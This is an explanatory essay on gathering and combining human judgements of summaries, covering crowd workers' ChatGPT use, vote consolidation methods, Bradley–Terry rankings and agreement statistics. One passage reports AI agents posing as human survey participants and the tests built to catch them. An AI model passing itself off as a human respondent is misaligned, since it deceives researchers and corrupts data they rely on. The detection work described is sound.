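The same team repeated the task on Prolific and got a similar estimate of about a third. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) describe a larger experiment with 720 workers in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They directly asked some workers not to use AI and showed them the text as an image, which is harder to copy. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers with strong evidence against them, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, admitted using it.

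Newer evidence suggests that AI use is rare in most online research. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the Prolific records of 408 weekly ChatGPT users to their donated chat histories. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% figure leaves out other chatbots, which most of the workers also used, and workers who wanted to hide their AI use may not have volunteered.

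The estimates of a third and 1% can both be right because they come from different tasks. Writing a summary is slow for a person and instant for a chatbot, so it is more tempting to hand over than most Prolific studies. The temptation is somewhere in between for comparing summaries, which takes as much reading as writing one but only a single click to answer.

Sehgal and colleagues found that more than half of the AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended questions, so it does not check preference labels collected as choices or ratings. Researchers also approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, so a worker who relies on ChatGPT can keep a high approval rate.

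Suspected AI use can also differ between marketplaces. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey in summer 2025 on Prolific and on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed, with about 50 people on each. They flagged anyone who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. This applied to 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group, even though everyone had an approval rate above 98%. The workers who judged the *SCURank* summaries came from Mechanical Turk and needed an approval rate of only 90%. Their approval rates are no evidence that they worked without AI, though the survey doesn't show that they used it.

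Older ways of catching careless workers also miss AI use. The workers Xu and Malkin flagged took no less time than the others, so a minimum time like Gillick and Liu's 25 seconds would not have caught them. Chatbots can easily pass simple attention checks, though the wording of their answers can give them away. When asked the shape of a red ball, most of the flagged workers answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others answered "round" or "circle".

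Only 67% of the flagged workers correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the other workers, although current chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think that some people use AI for the written answers and click carelessly through the other questions. If so, a preference comparison from such a worker may be close to random.

Some apparent workers may be AI agents rather than people. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to catch agents, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Sehgal and colleagues cite a lower estimate of no more than 1% on most platforms. That estimate comes from a study whose lead author works for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* A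 failed test doesn't prove that an agent was responsible, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes recent papers that trace most bad answers to people.

For a baseline, it makes a difference which of them is responsible. Random clicking makes a model judge look worse than it is, because nothing can match a coin toss reliably. Answers from a chatbot can make it look better, as labels from automated data labelling could. Suppose a judge matches real human choices on 70% of pairs. If a fifth of the labels come from workers who asked a similar model, and the judge matches those 95% of the time, its measured agreement becomes

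0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%

The judge has gained five points without getting any better at predicting what people prefer. Another judge that predicted those preferences equally well but resembled the workers' chatbot less would gain fewer points and wrongly rank below it.

Workers' use of AI is less of a problem when the aim is to collect good text. Among summaries from Prolific, the ones that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as machine-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the human-written ones, so a developer might want to train on the machine-written summaries.

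### When a crowd is good enough

If the labels are meant to show which summary ordinary readers prefer, people who study summarisation have no special authority. Three students from one field are a poor sample of readers. Crowd workers aren't a perfect sample, but a researcher can recruit several hundred of them from different backgrounds and see whether their preferences differ.

Crowd workers' preference for copied opening sentences can be reasonable. The *SummEval* experts gave the first three sentences of a news article scores close to those of the best systems on all four qualities. In Gillick and Liu's study, however, each summary had to cover ten articles, which the opening of one can't do, and the workers hadn't seen the other nine.

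For targets such as factual consistency, crowd labels can replace expert ones only if the workers have shown that they can do the task. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a study of how to find reliable Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries, warns that a simple qualification filter isn't enough. Approved and specially qualified workers scored 62% in *LongEval*, which supports that warning. Gillick and Liu recommended calibrating non-experts on summaries that experts had already scored.

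A test with planted errors is more direct. Suppose each applicant judges 20 pairs in which one summary contains a known mistake, and the researcher keeps those who get at least 18 right. Someone who is right 62% of the time would pass less than 1% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time, like the Upwork freelancers, would pass about two times in three. The test therefore rejects some good workers but admits almost no bad ones. The researcher can also have experts label a sample of the real pairs to check that the skill carries over.

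A chatbot might also pass this test, so researchers need other safeguards. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which had people label posts about well-being, is a useful example. The researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known AI browsers and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post's text. They also hid three attention checks in every 30 posts and dropped the answers of anyone who failed two. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a video-based check that 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of AI agents passed.

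Strict screening also changes whom the labels represent. Workers who catch 18 of 20 planted errors read more carefully than most people, and they would probably choose the library summary with the right number of weeks. A borrower glancing at the summaries on a phone might prefer the other.

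## Combining several answers into one label

Consolidation combines several labellers' judgements of the same pair of summaries into one label. The simplest method is a majority vote.

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single labeller. To see by how much, take a question with a correct answer, such as which summary contains no false statement. Assume that each labeller is right 75% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly one is wrong, which can happen in three ways:

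0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

With five labellers, the majority is right when none, one or two of them are wrong:

0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² = 0.896

Adding two more labellers per pair helps less each time. For the 600-pair job, going from one labeller to three takes 1,200 extra answers and adds 9.4 percentage points, while going from three to five takes another 1,200 and adds 5.3.

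AWS's *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* explains that adding just a second labeller doesn't make the final label more accurate. If the two agree, the label is the same as either would have given alone. If they disagree, a coin toss picks between them. Overall, the result is right 75% of the time, the same as with one labeller.

All of this depends on the labellers' mistakes being unrelated. If three labellers always make the same mistakes, the second and third votes only repeat the first, and the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as one labeller. Real labellers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that on 15% of pairs all labellers overlook the same error and choose the wrong summary, and that on the rest each is independently right 88.2% of the time. Each labeller is then still right on 75% of pairs overall. A majority of three is right on 81.7%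 and a majority of five on 83.8%, but adding more labellers can't raise this above 85%.

Voting makes the label less likely to be correct on pairs that mislead most people. If only 30% of labellers would notice the wrong number of weeks in the library summary and choose B, a single labeller is right 30% of the time, a majority of three 21.6% of the time, and a majority of five 16.3% of the time.

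### Giving better labellers more weight

A majority vote counts careful and careless labellers equally. Suppose a labeller who is right 90% of the time says A, and two who are right 60% of the time say B. If A is correct, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The answers are four times as likely if A is correct. The same sum in terms of odds, assuming that A and B were equally likely to begin with, is:

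odds for A = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 9 × (2/3)² = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance that A is correct, so the single good labeller overrules the majority. Anyone who is right more than about 69% of the time would overrule two people who disagree with her and are each right 60% of the time.

The researcher rarely knows how accurate her labellers are. She could count each person's mistakes if she had the correct answers, or work out the most likely answers if she knew each person's accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the answers and the accuracies together, using a method called expectation maximisation. They wrote about errors in patients' medical records, but the method works for any task where several people sort the same items into categories.

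Imagine that Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same ten pairs. The researcher starts by guessing the labels, using a majority vote. Ana disagrees with the majority on one pair, Ben on another, and Cleo on four. Next, the researcher treats the guessed labels as correct and estimates each person's accuracy, which gives 90% for Ana, 90% for Ben and 60% for Cleo. She then uses those accuracies to weigh the votes again:

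| How the votes fell | Number of pairs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 4 | 99% |
| Ana and Ben against Cleo | 4 | 98% |
| Ana and Cleo against Ben | 1 | 60% |
| Ben and Cleo against Ana | 1 | 60% |

A two-to-one vote now means different things depending on who voted which way. Cleo's objection hardly matters when Ana and Ben agree, and Cleo's vote shifts the result only slightly when they disagree.

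The researcher then estimates the accuracies again from these probabilities. For example, on the pair where Ana disagreed with the others, she has a 40% chance of being right, so she gets credit for 0.4 of a correct answer. Estimated accuracy falls to 89% for both Ana and Ben, and to 52% for Cleo, barely better than guessing. The researcher repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The full model is a little richer than this. Instead of one accuracy, each labeller has a table of how often they give each answer when the correct label is A and when it is B. The probability of a label is then

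P(correct label is k) ∝ p_k × π₁(k, answer 1) × π₂(k, answer 2) × π₃(k, answer 3)

Here p_k is the share of all items with label k, and π₁(k, answer 1) is the chance that labeller 1 gives that answer when k is correct. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the researcher calculates the product for A and for B, then divides each product by the sum of the two.

The table is useful when a labeller favours one side of the page. Suppose she says A 95% of the time when A is correct, but also 40% of the time when B is correct. If she says A, the odds for A are multiplied by only 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. If she says B, the odds for B are multiplied by 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12, so an answer that goes against her habit counts for more. But the table has rows only for A and B, so it can't capture a habit such as choosing the longer summary, unless the longer one always appears in the same place.

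### When most labellers share a bias

Multiplying the labellers' chances is valid only if, for a given correct label, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This condition can easily fail for summaries, because several labellers may miss the same smoothly written error.

Say three labellers judge 100 pairs of summaries for factual consistency. In 70 pairs the accurate summary also reads better, and in the other 30 the better-written summary contains an error. Two labellers skim and always choose the summary that reads better. The third checks every fact and is always right.

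The majority vote follows the two skimmers on all 100 pairs. Measured against those labels, the skimmers are right 100% of the time and the careful labeller 70% of the time, the reverse of their true accuracies. The next round gives the skimmers more weight, so the labels don't change in that round or any later one. The method ends up with 30 wrong labels, the same number as a majority vote.

Expectation maximisation also makes those errors harder to find. A majority vote would record them as two-to-one splits, which a researcher might check again. Expectation maximisation instead gives the wrong labels a probability close to 100%, because it has estimated that the only person who disagreed is unreliable. This conclusion is sensible if mistakes are unrelated, as the model assumes, because two people who agree 100 times out of 100 are then much more likely to be always right than to have made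 the same 30 mistakes.

A few pairs with known answers could solve the problem, though more answers from similar people would not. The researcher could mix in pairs with planted errors and estimate each labeller's accuracy from those alone. If the careful labeller got 95% of them right and each skimmer got 55%, the odds would favour her answer over theirs by about 13 to 1.

Weighting labellers by their estimated accuracy only works when the question has known correct answers that can be planted to test them. If the question is which summary a borrower would rather read, the method can't distinguish a labeller with unusual taste from a careless one, and it gives both less weight. "Accuracy" is then a misleading name for the estimate, because it measures how often a labeller agrees with the others.

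### What SageMaker Ground Truth does

For text classification, SageMaker Ground Truth uses its own variant of expectation maximisation. The exact algorithm is proprietary, according to an AWS engineer, so nobody outside Amazon can check the details. The same engineer recommended at least three workers for every job, because when two disagree, it is hard to know whom to believe.

But Amazon has published demonstration code in *Understanding Annotation Consolidation* that illustrates the approach. The program starts by assuming that every worker is right 70% of the time, so the first round picks the same winners as a majority vote. It then runs for up to 20 rounds and stops early if the fit hardly improves.

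The program's main change to the original method is to pull each worker's estimated accuracy towards the average for all workers. In a job with equal numbers of As and Bs, the result is three quarters the worker's own estimate and one quarter the average. Workers with records of 90%, 60% and 60% would count as 85%, 62.5% and 62.5%. In the earlier example, the good worker's answer, A, would still win, but its odds would fall from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

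This pull is a sensible precaution against judging people on a handful of answers, but in this code it is just as strong for someone who has judged 400 pairs as for someone who has judged five. A newcomer who happened to agree with the others five times out of five could therefore get more influence than a worker with 90% agreement over a long record. The production version may handle this differently.

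The service also reports a confidence score with each label. In keeping with AWS's definition of a label, the score in the demonstration is the estimated probability that the winning label is the true one, not the share of people who chose it. If 100 workers with an accuracy of 60% each split 60 to 40 in favour of Summary A, the odds for A are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, and the confidence is 99.97%. Only the separate answers show how divided the labellers were.

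According to AWS's *Labeling job output data*, the service sets the confidence score to 0.00 in jobs with one worker per item. A researcher who routinely discards labels with low confidence would lose the whole dataset.

All of this applies to the standard template, where workers sort texts into categories. A researcher who builds a custom page, perhaps to shuffle the summaries for each labeller, has to combine the answers herself. She can attach a program that runs when the answers come in, but AWS's *Using pre-annotation and post-annotation Lambda functions* states that Ground Truth "does not offer further processing of the data". Amazon's sample program reads the answers but leaves the customer to write the rule for combining them. If she attaches no program, Ground Truth stores every worker's answer, according to AWS News.

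If the page records "left" or "right", her program must match each answer to the summary it refers to before counting, or it will add up votes for different texts. It must also handle missing answers, because the service passes on the annotations when everyone has finished or when the time for the task runs out, whichever comes first. Some pairs may therefore arrive with two answers and no majority. Expectation maximisation needs each person's answers across many pairs, so it is easier to run on the stored files once the job is over.

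Rankings need the same extra work. The consolidation functions that AWS describes for its predefined tasks cover categories, boxes drawn around objects, regions of an image and names in a text, but not rankings. With the Text Ranking template, workers can rank summaries separately for qualities such as clarity, and customers can allow ties. AWS's *Power Your LLM Training and Evaluation* says that the output file keeps each worker's ranking separate, and points customers to example notebooks for turning the rankings into a single dataset.

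### Amazon's test on birds

Amazon demonstrated consolidation on 302 photographs of birds, each labelled by five workers. It compared three ways of choosing the label: using one worker's answer, taking a majority vote with ties broken at random, and running its modified version of the Dawid and Skene method. To see how the number of workers affected the results, it drew random samples of one to five answers per photograph, 20 times for each sample size.

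With two workers per photograph, Amazon's method made 20% fewer errors than a single worker, while the majority vote made about as many errors as a single worker. Amazon's method could break ties in favour of the worker who agreed more often with other workers. With all five workers, the advantage almost disappeared. Amazon's method got 273 photographs right (90.4%) and the majority vote got 272 (90.1%). Amazon's method corrected two of the majority vote's mistakes but mislabelled one photograph that the vote had got right.

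A difference of one photograph could easily be due to random tie-breaking. AWS attributes the close result to an easy set of photographs and reports that the gap was larger on some other datasets, but gives no figures. Its method should help most when workers differ a lot in skill and each item has few answers.

The vote got 30 photographs wrong, and Amazon's method corrected two of them, leaving 28 that both got wrong. These were some of the hardest in the set, and workers often mixed up parrots, sparrows and canaries. Better weighting can't do much when most workers mistake a canary for a sparrow.

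Birds are still an easier case than summaries. A bird's species doesn't depend on what the workers think, and Amazon had a file of correct species to score the results against. Without such a file for summaries, a researcher can calculate how often two consolidation methods agree but can't tell which of them is right.

Having more categories also helps. The birds came from at least eight groups, so wrong votes could be split among several answers, and the correct species could win with two votes out of five. In a comparison of two summaries, every mistaken vote goes to the same wrong answer.

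### From votes on pairs to scores for systems

Researchers often care less about any single pair than about which system writes better summaries. The usual tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength, s, and predicts how often people will prefer one system's summary to another's:

P(X beats Y) = s_X ÷ (s_X + s_Y)

This formula is equivalent to the one used to train reward models, with s = e^r. A reward model scores each summary separately, whereas here each system gets one score for all its summaries.

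Suppose labellers compare systems X and Y on 30 articles and prefer X on 20. They also compare Y and Z on 30 articles and prefer Y on 20. Strengths of 4 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z fit these results exactly, since 4 ÷ (4 + 2) and 2 ÷ (2 + 1) are both two thirds. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Nobody has compared X with Z, but the model predicts that X would win 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80% of the time.

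A simple win rate can't account for the strength of a system's opponents. A fourth system that won 20 of 30 comparisons against Z would have the same 67% win rate as X, even though X's wins came against a stronger system. The model would give the fourth system a strength of 2, the same as Y.

When there are more results than the strengths can match exactly, a program adjusts them until each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This can hide a real pattern. Say the researcher does compare X with Z, and each wins 15 times out of 30. The best fit now predicts the following:

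| Comparison | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 67% | 56% |
| Y against Z | 67% | 56% |
| X against Z | 50% | 61% |

The model ranks X above Z, although labellers liked the two equally in direct comparisons. With only 30 articles per comparison, chance could explain these results. They could also arise because people notice different things in different pairs, such as length when comparing X with Y and a factual error when comparing X with Z. A single strength per system can't represent this, so the model's predictions are worth checking against the actual results before publishing a ranking.

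The model's estimates also depend on whether it is fitted to the separate votes or to the consolidated labels. Suppose three labellers judge each of 30 pairs of summaries from X and Y, and every pair splits two to one for X. After a majority vote, X has won all 30. No finite ratio of strengths fits that perfectly, so the estimate keeps growing. The separate votes are 60 to 30, which makes X twice as strong as Y. To rank systems, it is therefore usually better to skip consolidation and use every vote. The 90 votes still come from only 30 articles, so the margin of error should not treat them as independent.

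A ranking of five summaries can go into the model as ten comparisons. The same caution applies, because one person made all ten in one sitting. Ties have to be either left out or counted as half a win each, as in a simple win rate.

The systems' strength scores reflect any biases the labellers share. If most labellers favour longer summaries, a wordy system will get a high score, and collecting more votes will narrow the margin of error without removing the bias.

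## How often people agree on the better summary

In OpenAI's Reddit project, Stiennon and colleagues found that two trained labellers comparing the same two summaries chose the same one 72% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 72% still leaves a lot of disagreement. But the researchers who designed the task agreed with each other only slightly more often, 73% of the time on one set of comparisons.

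### Correcting for chance

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two labellers give the same answer. If Ana and Ben compare 100 pairs of summaries and make the same choice on 73, their agreement rate is 73%. Suppose each of them chose Summary A half the time. If they had chosen at random at that rate, both would have picked A on about 25 pairs and both would have picked B on about 25, so they would have agreed on about 50 by chance.

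Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.73 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. When A and B are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 60% agreement gives 0.20 and 85% gives 0.70.

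Chance agreement is lower when there are more options. The experienced labellers in the study by Gooding and colleagues had a kappa of 0.59 when picking the best of five summaries. If all five were equally popular, chance agreement would be 20% and a kappa of 0.59 would mean agreeing 67% of the time. They would then agree less often than Ana and Ben but have a higher kappa. The tasks were different, so we can't tell from either number which group was more careful.

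Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of labellers, even if some of them skipped items. It can also treat a 4 and a 5 on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5, which ordinary kappa can't. For a choice between two options, the two measures are usually almost the same. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed 56.0% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that gives a kappa of 0.12, close to the reported alpha of 0.118.

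### How 99.5% agreement can give a kappa of zero

Correcting for chance rightly makes 73% agreement look worse, but it can also give near-perfect agreement a score near zero. For example, *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants set aside a user's stored preference when they should. Each item consists of two situations, and two people checked 200 items to see whether the situations made a proper comparison. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199.

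One rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of them. Their agreement would have been the same whichever item the second rater rejected. Observed agreement therefore equals the agreement expected by chance, and kappa is 0.

In another check, the same two people judged whether the user's request made sense in each of 400 situations. One rejected three and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed on 391 situations, or 97.75%, which was slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. In a third check, both accepted all 400 items, and kappa was undefined because its formula divided zero by zero.

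The kappa of zero means only that the data contain almost no evidence on whether the two raters would spot the same bad items, since they found hardly any. It does not mean that they were guessing. They also judged whether the preference applied in each situation, a question with about as many yeses as noes. Their agreement there was 99.25%, slightly lower than the 99.5% above, but kappa was 0.985. Similarly, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of 0.067, because they marked nearly everything as correct.

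Preference comparisons usually avoid this problem, since shuffling the summaries makes A and B about equally common. But it can come back if the researcher calculates kappa on the names of the systems. Suppose two labellers each prefer a strong system's summary on 90 of 100 pairs and a weak system's on the other 10, and they agree on 86 pairs.

| What the researcher records | Chance agreement | Kappa |
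|---|---|---|
| Which letter won, A or B | 50% | 0.72 |
| Which system won | 82% | 0.22 |

Both rows record the same choices by the labellers. The kappa of 0.72 fairly describes how well they agree on which summary is better. The kappa of 0.22 reflects, more narrowly, whether they prefer the weak system on the same pairs. They don't agree on this very well, since each preferred the weak system on ten pairs but only three of those pairs were the same. If a paper reports kappa without the agreement rate and the share of each answer, readers can't tell which of these situations it describes.

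### How OpenAI trained and checked its labellers

OpenAI's Reddit project is the best-documented case of people comparing summaries at scale. The company took care with its labellers because those in an earlier project had liked summaries that copied from the text and had often disagreed with the researchers. The models from that earlier project wrote summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers thought were fairly poor.

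For the Reddit project, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few labellers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group recruited through Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. In a voluntary survey that 21 labellers answered, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

New labellers began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

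In the main task, labellers interpreted each summary before seeing the post, then marked their choice on the nine-point confidence scale. Since people use such scales differently, the researchers calculated, for each labeller, the level of confidence at which the researchers could expect to agree with her 80% of the time.

Most comparisons in this dataset have a label from only one person. To measure agreement, the researchers drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. In a 600-pair job, that would mean giving 60 to 120 pairs to several people and the rest to one person each. This is much cheaper than collecting three answers for every pair, but the estimate of agreement is rough. If two labellers agree on 72% of 120 shared pairs, the standard error (the typical error from checking only those pairs) is about 4 percentage points.

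The researchers showed labellers the cases where they had disagreed with others. They also ran a chat room for discussing difficult comparisons, held office hours and sometimes arranged video calls. Occasionally they did the comparisons themselves to check how well each labeller still agreed with them, and they dismissed the weakest performers.

Labellers' standards can also shift over months of work or when new people join. To check for this, the researchers had labellers in most batches compare summaries from a model trained to imitate people with human-written reference summaries, and tracked how often each kind won. The rates stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that standards weren't drifting, at least for those pairs, but a bias present from the start would also have produced constant rates.

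### What the figures show

OpenAI ignored how confident people were when calculating agreement with the researchers, and left out comparisons where either person had no preference. The last column below assumes that A and B were equally common.

| Who was compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers with researchers, on summaries from one small model | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| Researchers with each other, on summaries from the same model | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
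| Labellers with researchers, estimated for the whole training set | 73% ± 3 | 0.46 |
| Labellers with each other, in the training set | 72% | 0.44 |
| Majority of three labellers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Weakest labellers with researchers, on the hardest pairs | about 65% | 0.30 |
| Best labellers with researchers, on the easiest pairs | about 85% | 0.70 |
| Researchers with each other, on cases they had discussed | about 95% | 0.90 |

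The ± figures are one standard error each. The four-point difference between the first two rows is smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't show that labellers agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed among themselves. The rows do suggest that the training had gone about as far as it could, because a labeller can hardly learn to match several researchers much more often than they match one another.

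The range from 65% to 85% reflects both the labellers' skill and the difficulty of the pairs. The hardest pairs were two summaries from one model trained with human feedback, while the easiest paired a model's summary with the human-written reference. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest, so difficulty alone could account for most of the range. Agreement rates should therefore fall as summarisers improve and their outputs become harder to tell apart, even if the labellers' skill stays the same.

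Leaving out comparisons where someone had no preference raises the agreement rate. If these made up one comparison in ten, and people forced to choose agreed on half of them, 77% agreement would fall to about 74%. Studies that force a choice will therefore tend to report lower agreement than OpenAI did, even if their labellers are just as good.

### Does discussion find the right answer?

In the table, researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed with each other 95% of the time. This could mean that most disagreements are mistakes that people correct once someone points them out, or that people give way to each other.

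The two labellers chose Summary A for the library notice even though it gives the wrong number of weeks. The first missed the error, and the second noticed it but forgave it. If the first rereads the notice and switches to B, she has corrected a mistake. The second had no mistake to correct, so if she switches because her colleague is more senior or more stubborn, the agreement rate rises by just as much without anyone learning anything about the summaries.

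People can also agree because they follow the same convention. When OpenAI had labellers score summaries for accuracy on a seven-point scale, the instructions capped the score at 5 if the summary contained anything not in the post, however small. Two labellers who follow that rule will agree more often than two who don't. The rule is sensible, but a cap of 4 or 6 would have raised agreement just as much.

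Conventions were fine for OpenAI's purposes, since the training was meant to get labellers to share the researchers' judgment. OpenAI selected labellers partly for agreeing with the researchers, then corrected them when they didn't. A labeller who consistently cared more about accuracy than the researchers did would have had a low agreement rate, just as a careless one would, though a video call might have revealed the difference. The 77% figure therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that new readers without the training would choose the same summaries.

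A researcher could test whether discussion corrects mistakes or mostly produces conformity by collecting everyone's private choice and reason beforehand. She could include pairs in which only one of three people had noticed a planted error. That person should usually persuade the other two if discussion corrects mistakes, and usually give way if it mostly produces conformity. She could then give everyone new pairs to judge alone, since people who merely gave way would go back to disagreeing. OpenAI's 95% is a single overall figure and can't separate these explanations, since either would have produced it.

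### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is easy to measure, but people usually want to know how often labellers are right. With some strong assumptions, researchers can estimate this from the agreement rate.

Assume that one summary in each pair really is better, that Ana picks it with probability a and Ben with probability b, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give:

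P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If they are equally accurate, b can be replaced by a, and the equation rearranges to

a = (1 + √(2 × P(agree) − 1)) ÷ 2

For labellers who agree 72% of the time, this gives an accuracy of (1 + √0.44) ÷ 2, or about 83%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because two people disagree whenever just one of them is wrong.

The OpenAI figures allow a rough test of this. If each labeller is right 83% of the time, a majority of three is right about 92.5% of the time. The researchers' 73% agreement with each other implies that each of them is right about 84% of the time. The majority should then match a researcher on

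0.925 × 0.839 + 0.075 × 0.161 = 0.788

or 79% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found 77%, up from 72% for a single labeller. Estimating the researchers' accuracy from that 72% instead gives a prediction of 78%. For such a simple model, this is a good fit.

Agreement with researchers rises from 72% to 77% when three labellers vote, which suggests that many disagreements come from someone departing from a choice that most of the others would make. The rise would not occur if 44% of pairs had an obvious winner that everyone picked and the other 56% were pure toss-ups. Two labellers would then agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the rest, which also makes 72%. But the majority of three would still match researchers only 72% of the time, because three votes on a toss-up predict a researcher's choice no better than one.

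The assumptions still matter because some pairs are harder than others, as the researchers' range of 65% to 80% shows. The 72%, 73% and 77% figures also come from different subsets of the data, so a match to within a couple of points is partly luck.

A more serious problem is that nothing in the calculation identifies which answer is right. Suppose that labellers and researchers all go by which summary reads more smoothly, and that each spots the smoother one about 83% of the time. Every agreement figure stays the same, including the gain from three votes. If the smoother summary is also the factually accurate one in 70% of pairs, each labeller picks the accurate summary only

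0.83 × 0.70 + 0.17 × 0.30 = 0.63

or 63% of the time, and a majority of three gets to about 67%. The agreement figures would suggest 83% and 92.5%. The equation even has a second solution, in which everyone is right 17% of the time, because people who are nearly always wrong in the same way agree just as often as people who are nearly always right.

Readers may also have different preferences, with no one making a mistake. If 83% of readers prefer one summary in each pair and 17% prefer the other, two readers picked at random will agree 72% of the time. In that case, the 83% is the share of readers who prefer the more popular summary.

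### Newer figures

People still disagree when the question is purely factual. In *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026), three people checked claims from machine-written summaries of financial reports. They saw the relevant evidence from the report and rated how well it supported each claim, from 1 to 5. The results below are from before any discussion.

| Type of claim | All three gave the same rating | Ratings within one point | Alpha |
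|---|---|---|---|
| A number, such as this year's income | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
| An interpretation, such as a trend or cause | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| A link between a number and its explanation | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

The order depends on how agreement is measured. Numbers had the lowest rate of identical ratings but the highest alpha, probably because the ratings for numbers were more spread out, which makes chance agreement less likely.

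In more than three quarters of the cases where the three people disagreed, their highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. Gaps that large look more like the result of people reading the evidence differently, or of one person missing something, than of some people marking more strictly than others.

These rates show more agreement than a direct comparison with OpenAI's 72% suggests, because they require three people to agree instead of two. If three labellers agree in pairs on 72% of A-or-B choices, all three agree on only 58%. The tasks are too different to compare much further, since it is easier to agree that evidence supports a claim when it plainly does than to agree on which of two similar summaries is better.

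Some recent papers use measures that make agreement look better. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) had two people rate each of 2,037 news summaries in four languages and reported agreement of 0.78 overall and 0.68 for clarity. Its index compares the spread of the ratings with the largest spread possible, so 0 means extreme disagreement rather than chance-level agreement. Two people who picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random would average 0.50 or 0.75, depending on how the spread is calculated, so a score of 0.78 is much less impressive than a kappa of 0.78.

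Other papers report a threshold for agreement. Nguyen and colleagues required evaluators to reach a kappa above 0.70 on practice tasks before they compared summaries, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* monitored alpha against a minimum of 0.7. On a balanced choice between two summaries, a kappa of 0.70 means 85% agreement, which OpenAI's best labellers reached only on the easiest pairs. A practice threshold helps screen out people who have misunderstood the task, but it doesn't show how well the others agree on the real pairs, especially if the practice pairs were easy.

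### Do the results hold up when someone repeats the study?

Even if individual labellers disagree a lot, a study could still reach the same conclusion about which system is better each time it is repeated. Researchers have started to test this by repeating each other's human evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the fifth round of a joint exercise that began in 2021. Part of it belongs to the ReproHum project, in which teams try to reproduce human evaluations from published papers.

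Two of those teams repeated the same comparison, which came from a 2022 paper by Gu, Ash and Hahnloser. The paper introduced MemSum, a program that summarises a long document by picking sentences from it, and compared it with an older program, NeuSum, on 63 medical papers. Each summary had seven sentences. People saw the medical paper's abstract and the two summaries, and chose the better summary overall. MemSum did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

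Two *ReproHum #0729-04* papers repeated the comparison, Mille and Lorandi (2025) with four students in Dublin and Junker (2025) with four in Bielefeld. Each of the eight students judged all 63 pairs.

| | Share of choices for MemSum | Kappa among evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 60% | Not available from the released results |
| Dublin | 53% | 0.023 |
| Bielefeld | 48% | 0.17 |

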